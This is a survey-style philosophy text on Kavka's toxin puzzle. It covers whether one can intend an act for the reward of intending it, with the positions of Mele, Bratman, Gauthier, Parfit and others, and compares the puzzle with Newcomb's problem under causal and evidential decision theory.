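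Donald Davidson's example is a man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once by pressing hard as he writes. He doubts that he is pressing hard enough for all ten. If all ten turn out to be legible, he has made them intentionally. If he also intended to make them, the example counts against the strong view, because he did not believe that he would. Setiya takes the example to show, at least, that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

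A defender of the strong view could answer that the man intended only to press as hard as he could, and hoped for ten copies. Bratman gives a similar answer about someone who tries for two goals, knowing that she can't achieve both. If she achieves one, she does so intentionally. But it would be irrational to intend both, so Bratman concludes that she intended only to try for each. If people can do something intentionally without strictly having intended it, the man's case may not refute the strong view. This answer requires an extra state of mind, which Bratman calls endeavouring. Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies states that are much like intentions.

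Suppose the woman in the toxin story thinks it 30 per cent likely that she will drink. On the strong view she does not intend to drink, but on the weak view she might, provided that being 70 per cent confident that she won't drink doesn't amount to believing it. Mele suggests an intermediate condition, on which nobody can intend to do what she believes she *probably* won't do, so the woman can't intend to drink. His diagnosis of the puzzle uses a more lenient condition, which requires only that she isn't convinced that she won't try to drink.

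| What intending to do something requires | The copier who is unsure of success | The agent who thinks it 30% likely that she will drink | The agent who is sure that she won't try to drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that one will do it (Grice, Harman, Velleman, Setiya) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Not believing that one won't do it (Bratman) | Passes | Passes, unless 70% confidence is belief | Fails |
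| Not believing that one probably won't do it (Mele) | Passes, unless he thinks failure likely | Fails | Fails |
| Not being convinced that one won't even try (Mele) | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The copier is already trying and doubts only that he will succeed, whereas the woman could easily swallow the toxin but doubts that she will choose to. Her figure of 30 per cent is hard to justify. In the afternoon, she will lose 10 by drinking and gain nothing, so if she is sure that she will still be rational and will remember the facts, she should put the probability of drinking close to zero. A figure of 30 per cent implies a fair chance that she will act irrationally. The more lenient conditions therefore seem to allow the intention only for people who doubt their own future rationality.

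If such a person did count as intending to drink, her expected payoff would be 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 97, more than the 90 she would get if she were certain to drink. But all these conditions are necessary, not sufficient. Someone who intends to do something is settled on doing it, and someone who gives herself a 70 per cent chance of backing out doesn't seem settled. (The cyclist is different, because he doubts his attention, not his decision.) Richard Holton and others allow for partial intentions, by analogy with partial beliefs, and perhaps she has one of those. The billionaire would then have to decide whether a partial intention earns the prize.

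### Reasons for acting and reasons for intending

A belief condition explains why the woman can't intend to drink *while* she expects not to, but not why she can't get rid of that expectation by deciding to drink. People usually come to expect that they will do something by deciding to do it.

Kavka answers that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. These reasons are features of the act, or of its possible consequences, that the agent values. If an intention were an inner command, the woman could simply give herself the command at midnight. But the prize is a consequence of the intention and not of the drinking, so it gives her an excellent reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink.

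Kavka compares intentions with beliefs. If the billionaire had instead offered a million dollars for believing that the moon is made of cheese, the agent would have good reason to want the belief. But the money would not be evidence about the moon, so she couldn't adopt the belief just because it paid. Kavka concludes that intentions, like beliefs, are "only partly volitional".

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, distinguishes a strict version of this explanation from a looser one. Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah defend the strict version, on which a person who deliberates can form an intention only by considering reasons for the act. The benefits of having the intention are then the wrong kind of reason and cannot lead her to form it. Rudy-Hiller attributes the looser version to Kavka himself, on which these benefits can lead her to form the intention unless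 she believes she will have no good reason for the act.

People do seem to form intentions for autonomous benefits. Clarke and Morauta each describe someone who decides now what to do later so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with something important. For example, a student might choose tonight between two equally good restaurants for Saturday so that she can concentrate on tomorrow's exam. Thomas Pink describes an agent who wants his later actions to match his present intentions, and who therefore forms one intention rather than another because it will be firmer. David Gauthier describes a person who intends to help someone later because this is the only way to get that person's help now.

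Some of these cases are better evidence against the strict version than others. The student would get peace of mind from either choice, so Hieronymi and Shah could say that it gives her a reason to make up her mind, but that only the merits of the restaurants bear on *which* intention she forms. Pink's case is harder to explain away, because only one of the two intentions is firm. Gauthier's case is too similar to the toxin puzzle to settle much. Once the person has had the help she wanted, returning it may only make her worse off, and philosophers disagree about whether she then has a reason to return it. Rudy-Hiller grants that such cases do not conclusively refute the strict version.

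The student and Pink's agent also have good enough reasons to *do* what they intend. Bratman's linking principle makes this a general requirement. An agent may form an intention partly for its autonomous benefits, provided she expects that carrying it out will be rational. The billionaire could therefore easily pay someone to intend to drink fruit juice. If the drink is harmless (c = 0), the woman has no reason to avoid it, and the prize can lead her to form the intention. The prize can't do this when she expects to have better reason not to drink.

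### An agent who can win

Even the looser version of Kavka's explanation may be too strong. Mele looks for someone who can intend to drink the toxin while convinced that he will have no reason to drink it. He begins with a man who arranges for the toxin to end up in his afternoon tea and expects to have forgotten about it by then. At midnight, the man can intend to drink the toxin unintentionally with his tea, although he knows he will have no reason to drink toxin. The man wins nothing because he has broken the rule against forgetting, but Mele thinks the case still refutes the general claim that every intention rests on a reason for the intended act.

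Mele's main character, Ted, keeps to the rules. Whenever a liquid toxin is near him, he ends up drinking it. He used to mistake toxins for water or iced tea, and later he drank them in his sleep. Now he is convinced that an evil genius will ensure he drinks any toxin that wouldn't kill him. He can't avoid drinking the toxin, but he can drink it intentionally or unintentionally, and he doesn't mind which. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, which he would need a reason to do. So when the billionaire makes his offer, Ted decides to drink the toxin at 12.01 the next afternoon and goes to bed confident that he has won.

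With the numbers used above, Ted gets 100 − 10 = 90 if he forms the intention and −10 if he doesn't, because he will be ill either way. Once the money is in his account, he can't avoid the illness by changing his mind, so he has no reason to change it. An ordinary agent can avoid the illness by changing her mind, and at midnight she already knows that she will.

Mele argues that it is rational for Ted to form the intention. By the next afternoon, Ted no longer has a reason to intend to drink, but he has no reason to stop intending to either, so keeping the intention is perhaps neither rational nor irrational. Kavka pointed out to Mele that nuclear deterrence might provide a more realistic case. Mele imagines a president who is convinced that retaliation would follow a nuclear attack whatever he did, because the surviving generals would ignore an order to hold back. Such a president could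 rationally form the intention to retaliate, and make it known, to deter the attack.

Ted might only be able to predict, not intend, something that will happen regardless. Mele replies that it is still up to Ted whether he drinks intentionally. Rudy-Hiller adds a more ordinary example, in which Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, can't get out of a crowded room during a philosophy talk. She can tell that within a minute she will start cursing involuntarily. To gain a sense of control, she decides to curse at once, and does. She seems to have intended something that she believed was going to happen anyway, although her decision did change when it happened.

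Mele concludes from Ted's success that ordinary agents fail because they are convinced that they won't even try to drink, and that their lack of a reason to drink matters only because it normally produces this conviction. Rudy-Hiller ties intentions more closely to reasons. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, which explain what moved the agent. Weak-willed people intend things that they don't think are justified, so an intention doesn't require a normative reason. But Rudy-Hiller argues that nobody can form an intention by deliberating if they believe they will have no motivating reason for the act. On his account, Ted has a motivating reason to drink, which is simply that he intends to drink and has no reason to drop the intention.

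This use of the intention as its own motive is doubtful. If someone asks Mele why he switched on his computer and he answers that he intended to, he has said that it wasn't an accident but hasn't given his reason. Rudy-Hiller points out that people sometimes act out of sheer wilfulness, only because they have decided to. But if a bare intention can be a motive, the ordinary agent would have that motive too, if she could form the intention and keep it until the afternoon. She can't, because she foresees that she would drop it and not drink the toxin, which is close to Mele's explanation.

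### What nobody can intend and what a rational agent cannot intend

Premise 4 is about what a person can *rationally* intend. A stronger claim would be that nobody can intend to do what she is convinced she won't even try to do, because no state of mind that coexists with this conviction counts as an intention. Rudy-Hiller calls this kind of limit metaphysical. If the limit is only rational, a person can have such an intention, but she is making some kind of mistake. Mele treats his condition about trying as a limit on intention itself, while Clarke treats it only as a limit on rational intention. Anscombe seems to allow that a person can intend to do something while fully believing she won't do it.

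If the limit comes from rationality, some people may be able to win the prize. A stubborn woman who always does what she has resolved to do, even when it has become pointless, could form the intention, drink the toxin and end up with 90. Mele would add that even stubborn people have reasons, and if her stubbornness gave her a reason to drink, she would fail his version of the billionaire's condition. Under looser terms, she would still win the prize and the rational woman would get 0.

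The rational woman might then wish to become stubborn. Kavka had already reached a similar conclusion about deterrence. A good leader who cannot intend to retaliate could start some process, such as re-education, that he hopes will change his values until he can. He would be treating his future self as another person to whom he hands control of the missiles. Kavka thinks it would be right for him to corrupt himself in this way if the stakes are high enough. The billionaire excludes such "gimmicks", but if someone offered a reward for an intention without excluding them, the agent might well change herself into a person who later has the intention, rather than form it on the spot.

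Kroon (2004), in *Just Imagine*, describes Kavka as separating rational options from rational agents. Forming the intention is the rational option because it has the best outcome, but no fully rational agent can take it. Kroon rejects this view for the toxin puzzle and for everyday threats. One of his examples is a woman who would be worse off leaving her cheating partner but could probably stop the cheating by sincerely threatening to leave.

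Kroon argues that rational agents can choose by imagining a situation and seeing what they would do in it, rather than by asking which option is rational. This alone doesn't help, since a woman who imagines the afternoon with the toxin will see herself leaving it in the vial. He proposes that an agent can also prepare an intention in imagination, and that this preparation can make an otherwise irrational act rational. He compares this to how someone afraid of heights resolves to make a bungee jump. The comparison is imperfect because the jumper may want to overcome his fear, which the jump helps him do, while the woman wants nothing that drinking the toxin could give her.

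### Forming an intention as a move in a decision tree

To represent the toxin puzzle, van Hees and Roy make the forming of an intention one of the moves in the decision tree:

```
Before midnight
 ├── form the intention ──> Afternoon
 │                           ├── drink ........ M − c = 90
 │                           └── don't drink .. M = 100
 └── don't form it ........................... 0
```

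Van Hees and Roy assume that the billionaire offers the drink only to someone who has formed the intention, so the agent has three possible plans. They place two demands on the plan she adopts. *Payoff maximisation* requires that no other plan have a higher expected payoff. *Consistency* requires that if her plan includes forming the intention to do something, it also includes doing it when the time comes.

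The plan with the highest payoff, 100, is to form the intention and then not drink. But an agent with this plan intends both to take on a commitment and to break it, so her plan is inconsistent. The two consistent plans are to form the intention and drink, which is worth 90, and not to form it, which is worth 0. No plan is therefore both consistent and payoff-maximising.

Van Hees and Roy prove that the same conflict can arise well beyond the toxin case. Take any decision tree in which an agent can form the intention to do an act a, and afterwards faces a choice between a and some other act b. Assume that her intentions fit together into a single plan and that, since she is an ideal agent, the plan covers every choice she will face if she follows it. Then some payoff function makes it impossible for her to meet both demands. The proof has four steps:

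1. Give a payoff of 1 to every completed history in which the agent forms the intention to do a, reaches the later choice and does b. Give 0 to every other history.
2. A plan now has a positive expected payoff only if it includes forming the intention to do a and then doing b. Every payoff-maximising plan therefore includes both.
3. By consistency, a plan that includes forming the intention to do a also includes doing a at the later choice.
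4. The agent cannot do both a and b at that choice, so no plan is both payoff-maximising and consistent.

The order of the moves matters, although van Hees and Roy don't make this fully explicit. If the agent could also reach the choice without forming the intention, and still collect the 1 by doing b, she could skip the intention and meet both demands.

The payoffs in this proof depend only on the history. Unlike the history of the two pilots, this history records forming the intention as a separate move, so an ordinary payoff function can reward it. The conflict comes from what the agent would gain by doing b afterwards.

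The proof shows that some payoffs lead to this conflict, not that every reward for an intention does. If the vial held a tonic that made the next day better by 10, forming the intention and drinking would be worth 110, and that plan would be both consistent and the best available. In the toxin tree, the conflict arises whenever c is greater than 0. Raising the prize doesn't remove the conflict, because M − c is less than M for every value of M.

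Kavka's diagnosis is slightly different. Van Hees and Roy let the agent form an intention as freely as she would perform an action, and find that none of her consistent plans is the best one. Kavka denies that anyone has this freedom. On his account, a rational agent cannot take the upper branch of the tree, even if she accepts some inconsistency. The tree fits the earlier moment in his story, when the woman plans to form the intention tonight and change her mind tomorrow. It fits less well at midnight, when she is trying to form the intention and failing.

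Van Hees and Roy regard the toxin puzzle as a one-person problem of reciprocation. Suppose a farmer can get help with today's harvest, worth 100 to him, only by sincerely intending to return the help next week, which would leave him 10 worse off. If nothing else depends on his keeping his word, he faces the same decision tree, and the best plan is to form the intention and then stay at home. If he considered only consistent plans, the best would be to form the intention and return the help, which would leave him with 90. Gauthier argues that a rational agent would do this, and that the woman should drink the toxin.

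## Whether it is rational to carry out an intention formed for its reward

The argument that a rational woman cannot win the billionaire's prize assumes that she won't drink the toxin in the afternoon. If drinking it were rational, she could expect to drink it, so she could intend to, and she would win. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that drinking is rational, even though by then the money is in her account and the toxin can only make her ill.

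### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

Gauthier starts with an agent who aims to make her life go as well as possible. On the usual view, she should always choose the act with the best expected consequences from then on. Gauthier thinks this policy will sometimes leave her with a worse life than she could have had. His main example is a farmer who is a poor liar, so he can get help with his harvest only if he sincerely intends to help his neighbour in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so breaking his word won't hurt him later. If he always chooses what is best from then on, he can't sincerely offer to return the help, and he harvests alone.

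The argument for returning the help has five steps:

1. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible. Its effects include the acts it leads to and also the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.
2. The farmer could sincerely promise his help and later change his mind, but he can't choose to do both. Someone who plans to break a promise isn't making it sincerely.
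3. The best course he can choose as a whole is therefore to promise his help and then give it.
4. He can choose this course only if he deliberates in a way that will lead him to give the help when the time comes.
5. That way of deliberating is therefore rational, and an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it. So he should return the help, even though keeping his labour to himself would then be better for him.

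An opponent could agree that the farmer would benefit from thinking this way, but insist that he would be fooling himself. People sometimes benefit from false beliefs, and his belief that he has good reason to return the help might be one of them. Gauthier rejects the comparison. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he denies that single acts have such a standard. Most of the later dispute is about whether Gauthier is right.

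Some commitments are not worth keeping. Suppose a man promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would be only a minor inconvenience to the other person, he should break the promise. Gauthier considers a rule that one should keep only those commitments it was rational to make, but this would excuse people from too many commitments. If a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, his offer was a mistake. Under this rule he could take the goods and pay nothing, and nobody who knew he reasoned this way would deal with him.

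Under Gauthier's own test, an agent should keep a commitment if, at the time of acting, keeping it will make her life go at least as well as it would have gone had she never made it. Otherwise, she should do whatever is now best for her. The man with the interview would be worse off keeping his promise than if he had never made it, so he can break it. The buyer has to pay if the goods are worth $100 to him, because he is then no worse off than if he had made no offer.

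In the toxin puzzle, where the prize is worth 100 and the illness is worth −10, making and keeping the commitment leaves the woman with 90 instead of 0, so she should drink. The 100 she would get by not drinking doesn't count against this, because she could never have chosen to intend to drink and then not drink. If the prize were worth only 5, drinking would leave her with −5, so she would have no reason to keep the commitment and could not make it in the first place.

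Gauthier offers another way to win to anyone who finds this mad. Suppose the billionaire would accept her intention as proven if she spent the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think a bad night and a day's illness worth a million dollars. But she could get the same money without the bad night by making up her mind to drink, so Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". His opponent can agree that making up her mind would be better than the couch, if she could do it. But on the couch she has no choice left when the toxin flows, so the case doesn't show that drinking it freely would be rational.

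### Why a failed threat is different

The same test gives a different result for threats. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share a lane. The neighbour at the far end decides to stop helping with its upkeep, since the nearer farmer will have to maintain his own stretch anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let the whole lane go to ruin. Suppose shared upkeep is worth 10 to him, maintaining the lane alone 4, and a ruined lane 0. If the threat works, he gets 10. If it fails and he carries it out, he gets 0, which is worse than the 4 he would have had without making it. He therefore shouldn't carry it out, and because he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make it.

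Promises and threats differ in when the agent has to act against his own interest. The farmer who promised to return help has to do so only after getting the help he wanted, whereas a threatener has to carry out his threat only after failing to get what he wanted.

In his 1984 defense of nuclear deterrence, Gauthier held that if an agent was right to make a threat, given what she knew at the time, she was also right to carry it out. By 1994 he thought this did not take into account that she had since learned that making the threat had left her worse off.

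Gauthier's new test has a drawback, which he shows with a harvest that depends on luck. For the farmer, getting help and returning it is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. A firm promise to return the help is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him with 0 instead of 5, so under Gauthier's test he wouldn't keep it. He can therefore promise to return the help only on the condition that his luck is good. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to the neighbour, who gets 9 by not helping, so the neighbour refuses and the farmer ends up with 5.

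Gauthier recovers some of this loss by letting the agent judge a whole policy at once. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money by retaliating this time and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Some threats are therefore rational as part of a policy, and Duncan MacIntosh's description of the 1994 theory as allowing assurances but not threats is true only of single threats. Gauthier still rules out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than if she had never had the policy.

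In essays published between 1996 and 1998, Gauthier extended the argument from promises to plans in general, including plans that affect nobody else. On this version, the woman should drink because the plan to intend and drink is the best one she could have adopted, not because she has made herself a promise. Gauthier didn't claim that a person owes her earlier self the loyalty she might owe a neighbour. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy, 2009) quotes him as saying that giving weight to an agent's abandoned concerns in her present decisions "would make no sense to her".

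### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he contrasts three kinds of planner. A myopic planner acts on her present preferences without asking what she will prefer later. In the toxin puzzle, she would set out to form the intention to drink and then not drink, but she can't knowingly adopt that plan. A sophisticated planner works out what she will want to do at the end and reasons backwards. She sees that she won't drink, so she doesn't form the intention and gets 0. A resolute planner decides at the start which whole course of action she prefers and sticks to it. She intends to drink, drinks and gets 90.

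Sophisticated planners can sometimes bind themselves in advance, for example by lying down on a couch and being strapped in. Gauthier argues that resolution is better because it brings the same benefits without the drawbacks of being restrained.

McClennen and Gauthier agree about the toxin but not about every plan. McClennen's planner sticks to the course that looked best at the beginning. Gauthier's planner asks again, when it is time to act, whether the plan has left her better off than having no plan. In the harvest that depends on luck, a resolute farmer would return the help even if he were unlucky. If his neighbour knew this, the neighbour would help, and the farmer's prospects would be worth 6.4 instead of 5. But one time in five the farmer would end up with 0, knowing that he could have avoided it.

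The two views would also differ on the toxin puzzle if the scanner sometimes missed a real intention. A woman who had resolved to drink whatever happened would drink even if she wasn't paid, and end up with −10. By Gauthier's test she shouldn't drink in that case, since without the plan she would have had 0. The only intention she could form would therefore be to drink if she was paid, and the billionaire might not accept that.

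### What a planner still controls

Bratman rejects both resolution and sophistication in a 1998 chapter, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman finds resolution too restrictive, because it doesn't let agents respond to a new ranking of their options. Sophistication is too permissive, because it can't explain why people should sometimes stick to an intention even though they would now prefer to do something else.

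Against resolution, Bratman argues that an agent can choose only among "her alternatives from now on". By the afternoon, the woman can no longer choose whether to intend to drink, only between 90 and 100. She is no longer choosing among plans, even if drinking belongs to the best plan she could have adopted.

Bratman proposes a no-regret condition to explain why people should sometimes resist a change of preference. The condition concerns how the agent will look back on her choice when the plan is over. Suppose someone decides before dinner to have one glass of wine, so that she can work afterwards. At the table she would rather have a second. By the end of the evening, she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she doesn't, so she should stick to her decision.

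The woman with the toxin can expect the opposite. If she drinks, she will look back on a day of pain that gained her nothing. If she doesn't, she will have the money and her health, with nothing to regret. She may be glad that she *intended* to drink, but that is no reason to be glad that she drank. The no-regret condition therefore supports the diner's resolve but gives the woman no reason to drink.

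Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) agrees that the later view matters but offers a counterexample to the no-regret condition. On its account, the agent should look back on how her intending self and her acting self were related, and ask whether she was right to trust herself. A defence of drinking based on self-trust may rely on the kind of ordinary reason that Kavka meant to exclude. If the agent breaks her resolutions, she may find it harder to make them in future, and if that loss is worth more than 10 to her, drinking is the better act from then on.

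Bratman does think it can be rational to carry out an intention without checking whether it is still a good idea. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that people with limited time need habits about when to reconsider, and that these habits can be justified by their general effects. He limits this to cases where people don't deliberate, to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. A woman facing a day of pain has good reason to stop and think, so a sensible habit would not lead her to drink the toxin.

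Gauthier can accept that the agent controls only the future, but he denies that all her reasons must concern the future. If she considers only future consequences, she will never be able to form the intention and will end up with 0.

### Whether a rational intention makes the act rational

In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff calls views "commitment accounts" if they hold that an intention can be a complete reason for acting, with no desire needed. He gives Gauthier's view as an example. Levy formulates the principle such a view needs in the toxin puzzle: if it is rational to intend to do something later, in the circumstances one expects, then it is rational to do it at that time if those circumstances arise, whatever one then prefers.

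The usual worry about this principle is that if intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, she could justify any foolish act by first intending it. Gauthier avoids the crudest version of this problem because, on his view, an intention counts only if the plan it belongs to leaves the agent better off. But the woman still has to explain why the benefits of intending to drink should count in favour of drinking, when drinking brings none of them.

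She might say that she has made herself a promise. Levy doubts that this promise would bind her morally, since she made it only to get rich and nobody suffers if she breaks it. At most she has a practical obligation, based on the promise's purpose of serving her interests overall. But not drinking now serves those interests better, by 10, so the obligation gives way. The person who receives a promise can also normally release the one who made it, and here they are the same person. Gauthier never explicitly makes the argument from self-promises, and his remarks about abandoned concerns suggest that he wouldn't.

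Gauthier's own argument is that drinking serves her interests because it is part of the best course. Levy first considers the objection that intending to drink and then changing her mind would be better. Gauthier has a good answer, which is that she could end up doing that but couldn't plan it, so it isn't a course she can compare with the others.

Levy's main objection is that a rational course can have an irrational part. Gauthier calls the course rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative course, 90 instead of 0. Levy argues that if outcomes are the standard for courses, we should presume that they are also the standard for acts, and not drinking has a better outcome than drinking. Gauthier could say that the course is rational because its parts are, but this would assume what he has to prove. Or he could say that the parts are rational because the course is, but Levy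 finds no argument for that. People may do better by sticking to good courses and still act irrationally at some point along the way.

This objection is less decisive than it looks. In 1994 Gauthier gave a reason for judging acts differently from courses of action, which is that an act's rationality depends on the way of deliberating that selects it. A critic can reject this, but can't just presume that we should judge each act by its own outcome, because Gauthier was arguing against that presumption. Levy has shown that Gauthier needs a further premise and that it is controversial, but not that it is false.

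Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticises Gauthier and McClennen over the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. Mele's earlier character Ted, who expects to swallow the toxin whatever he decides, shows how that link might not hold. He can rationally form the intention, but the next day he has no reason either to keep it or to drop it. By Gauthier's test, Ted should keep it, because it has left him better off. But Ted's case doesn't settle the dispute about the ordinary woman, because acting on her intention would give her a day of pain that she could otherwise avoid.

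### Does doing better prove anything?

The resolute woman ends up with 90 and the woman who reconsiders ends up with 0. This looks like strong evidence that the resolute woman is the more rational of the two. But the 90 and the 0 come from different situations:

| | She drinks | She doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| The money is in her account | 90 | 100 |
| The money never came | −10 | 0 |

Not drinking is better by 10 in both rows. The resolute woman is richer because her state of mind at midnight put her in the top row, and drinking only made her ill.

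Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, develops this objection with a case taken from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw him take the drug and needs no convincing. His insanity is still useful, but burning the manuscripts is pointless and hard to believe rational.

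Parfit directed this objection at an earlier version of Gauthier's view, on which acts are rational if they come from a beneficial disposition. The 1994 version seems to avoid it, because someone can take the drug without intending to burn anything, so burning the manuscripts isn't part of any commitment. The woman does have to intend to drink, so her drinking is more like keeping a promise than like an effect of a drug.

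Another of Parfit's examples is harder to answer. Two people are alone on an island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The other trains himself to ignore all threats, and this once saves his life. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands it over, but he will die if he refuses. He is still better off than if he had never become a threat-ignorer, since he would have died long ago. If past benefits can justify keeping a commitment, he should apparently refuse and let the bomb go off. Parfit thinks this is absurd. The example also seems to be a problem for the 1994 test, at least if the man's only effective policy was to ignore threats without exception, because the woman's reason to drink also depends on a benefit that she already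 has.

Parfit adds that, on the standard theory, the woman should become resolute if she can and if this would make her life go better, because becoming resolute is itself an act with good consequences. So both sides can advise her to change, and they disagree only about whether she is being rational when she later drinks. This disagreement affects whether she can win the prize, because if she still thinks that drinking would be irrational, she may not be able to form the intention by deliberating. She would then need a drug or a hypnotist, which the billionaire forbids, or would need to come to accept Gauthier's view.

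That belief would be worth 90 to her, but its value isn't evidence that it is true. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The belief would still be false, however much people gained from holding it. Gauthier accepts this point about beliefs, so he can't defend his theory merely by saying that people who believe it do better. He has to rely on his claim that there is no standard for single acts apart from the deliberation behind them. Parfit's examples make that claim hard to accept in general, but they don't refute the more modest view that it is rational to keep some commitments, like the farmer's, and not others.

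### Whether rational choice theory defeats itself

Gauthier complained that people who follow the usual view achieve their aims less well than they could. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, tries to defend rational choice theory against this complaint. He distinguishes an agent's *global* payoff, which covers the whole decision problem, from her *subsequent* payoff, which covers only the present choice onwards. An "anomalous" intention is an intention to do something that maximises the global payoff but not the subsequent one. Intending to drink the toxin is an example if we compare only the courses of action that the agent can successfully plan.

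"Globalists" such as Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational agent can always form an intention for its reward, while "localists" such as Kavka and Bratman hold that she can't. Fumagalli thinks agents can sometimes rationally form such intentions, depending on how much control they have over what they intend.

Fumagalli's main argument replaces the toxin with a payment. The billionaire gives the agent a million dollars if she intends to give one dollar back after receiving it. Once she has the money, returning the dollar is a pure loss, so a localist has to say that she can't rationally intend to return it. Fumagalli considers this absurd, since she would be giving up $999,999 for the sake of $1. If she doesn't care about a single dollar, one can raise the amount until she does.

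The example is persuasive, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Most people would return the dollar out of gratitude or honesty, and it is hard to imagine someone without such motives. Fumagalli says that we can adjust the payoffs to include these motives, but once we do, the agent again has no reason to accept the remaining loss. On the scale used here, a dollar is worth 0.0001, so the afternoon choice is between 99.9999 and 100, and the localist can say that it has the same structure as the choice between 90 and 100. A smaller cost makes failing to win more frustrating, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pay.

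Fumagalli also considers an agent who doubts that she can form the intention. If the prize were large enough, it would be rational for her to try. With a 5% chance of success, for example, trying would be worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, minus the effort. A localist can agree too, since Kavka allowed that people may have good reason to change themselves. This argument supports trying to acquire the intention but does not settle whether carrying it out is rational.

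Fumagalli's answer to the complaint therefore depends on which theory he is defending. If rational choice theory requires agents to maximise their global payoff, it doesn't require the woman to give up the prize. If it requires them to maximise what they can still get, she ends up with 0, and its defenders have to say, as Parfit does, that this is no objection to the theory. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, discusses several explanations of why the intention is so hard to form, including one close to Hieronymi and Shah's, on which "state-given" reasons such as the prize aren't real reasons for an intention.

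## What rival decision theories say about rewards for intentions

Gauthier and his critics disagree about plans and commitments, and decision theorists have a similar disagreement about predictions. The dispute about predictions bears on the toxin puzzle because the billionaire's scanner may in effect be a predictor, depending on what it detects. If the state it detects at midnight occurs only in people who will drink the toxin the next afternoon, nobody can win the prize without going on to drink, so rewarding that state amounts to rewarding predicted drinking. But if some people are in the state at midnight and then don't drink, the billionaire pays them too, and the reward is for the state itself.

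Under Kavka's terms, the woman may form the intention, get the money and then change her mind, but she can't plan to change it. So if an agent correctly foresees what she will do, her intention and her act go together, and a scanner that detects the intention also predicts the act.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known reward for predicted behaviour is in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent stands in front of a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind.

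Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes. Her choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, and taking both gives her $1,000 more whether it is full or empty. Under evidential decision theory, she should take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it is full. Given that she takes one box, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, she can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

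| | Newcomb's problem | Toxin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | $1,000,000 | M = 100 |
| What the prize depends on | A prediction of the agent's choice | The agent's intention at midnight |
| The act that goes with winning | Leaving $1,000 behind | Drinking the toxin |
| What that act costs | $1,000 | c = 10 |
| Whether the act can affect the prize | No | No |
| When the agent hears of the offer | Perhaps only after the prediction | Before the scan |
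| What she knows when she acts | Not whether the box is full | Whether the money has arrived |

In both cases, an earlier event determines whether the agent gets the prize, and the later act only makes her worse off. But the differences in the last two rows affect what the theories recommend.

### When the agent already knows the result

By the afternoon, the woman knows whether the billionaire has paid her. Drinking would leave her worse off by 10 either way, so under causal decision theory she should refuse.

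An evidential decision theorist agrees that she shouldn't drink, although she would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Drinking would otherwise be good evidence that the scanner had found the intention, but she already knows from her bank balance whether it did. Given what she knows, the best news about the rest of the day would be that she didn't drink.

Her answer would change if the bank didn't tell her until the evening. If the scanner is right 99% of the time, she would then expect 0.99 × 100 − 10 = 89 given that she drinks and 0.01 × 100 = 1 given that she doesn't, so she would drink. She would therefore be better off arranging, before the scan, not to see her balance until the toxin was gone. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against evidential decision theory because they think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something.

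Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to the toxin puzzle. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to drive him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the man is in the city, paying would only make him poorer, so both causal and evidential decision theorists would keep the money. If he can foresee this in the desert, he can't honestly say that he will pay, and the driver leaves him there.

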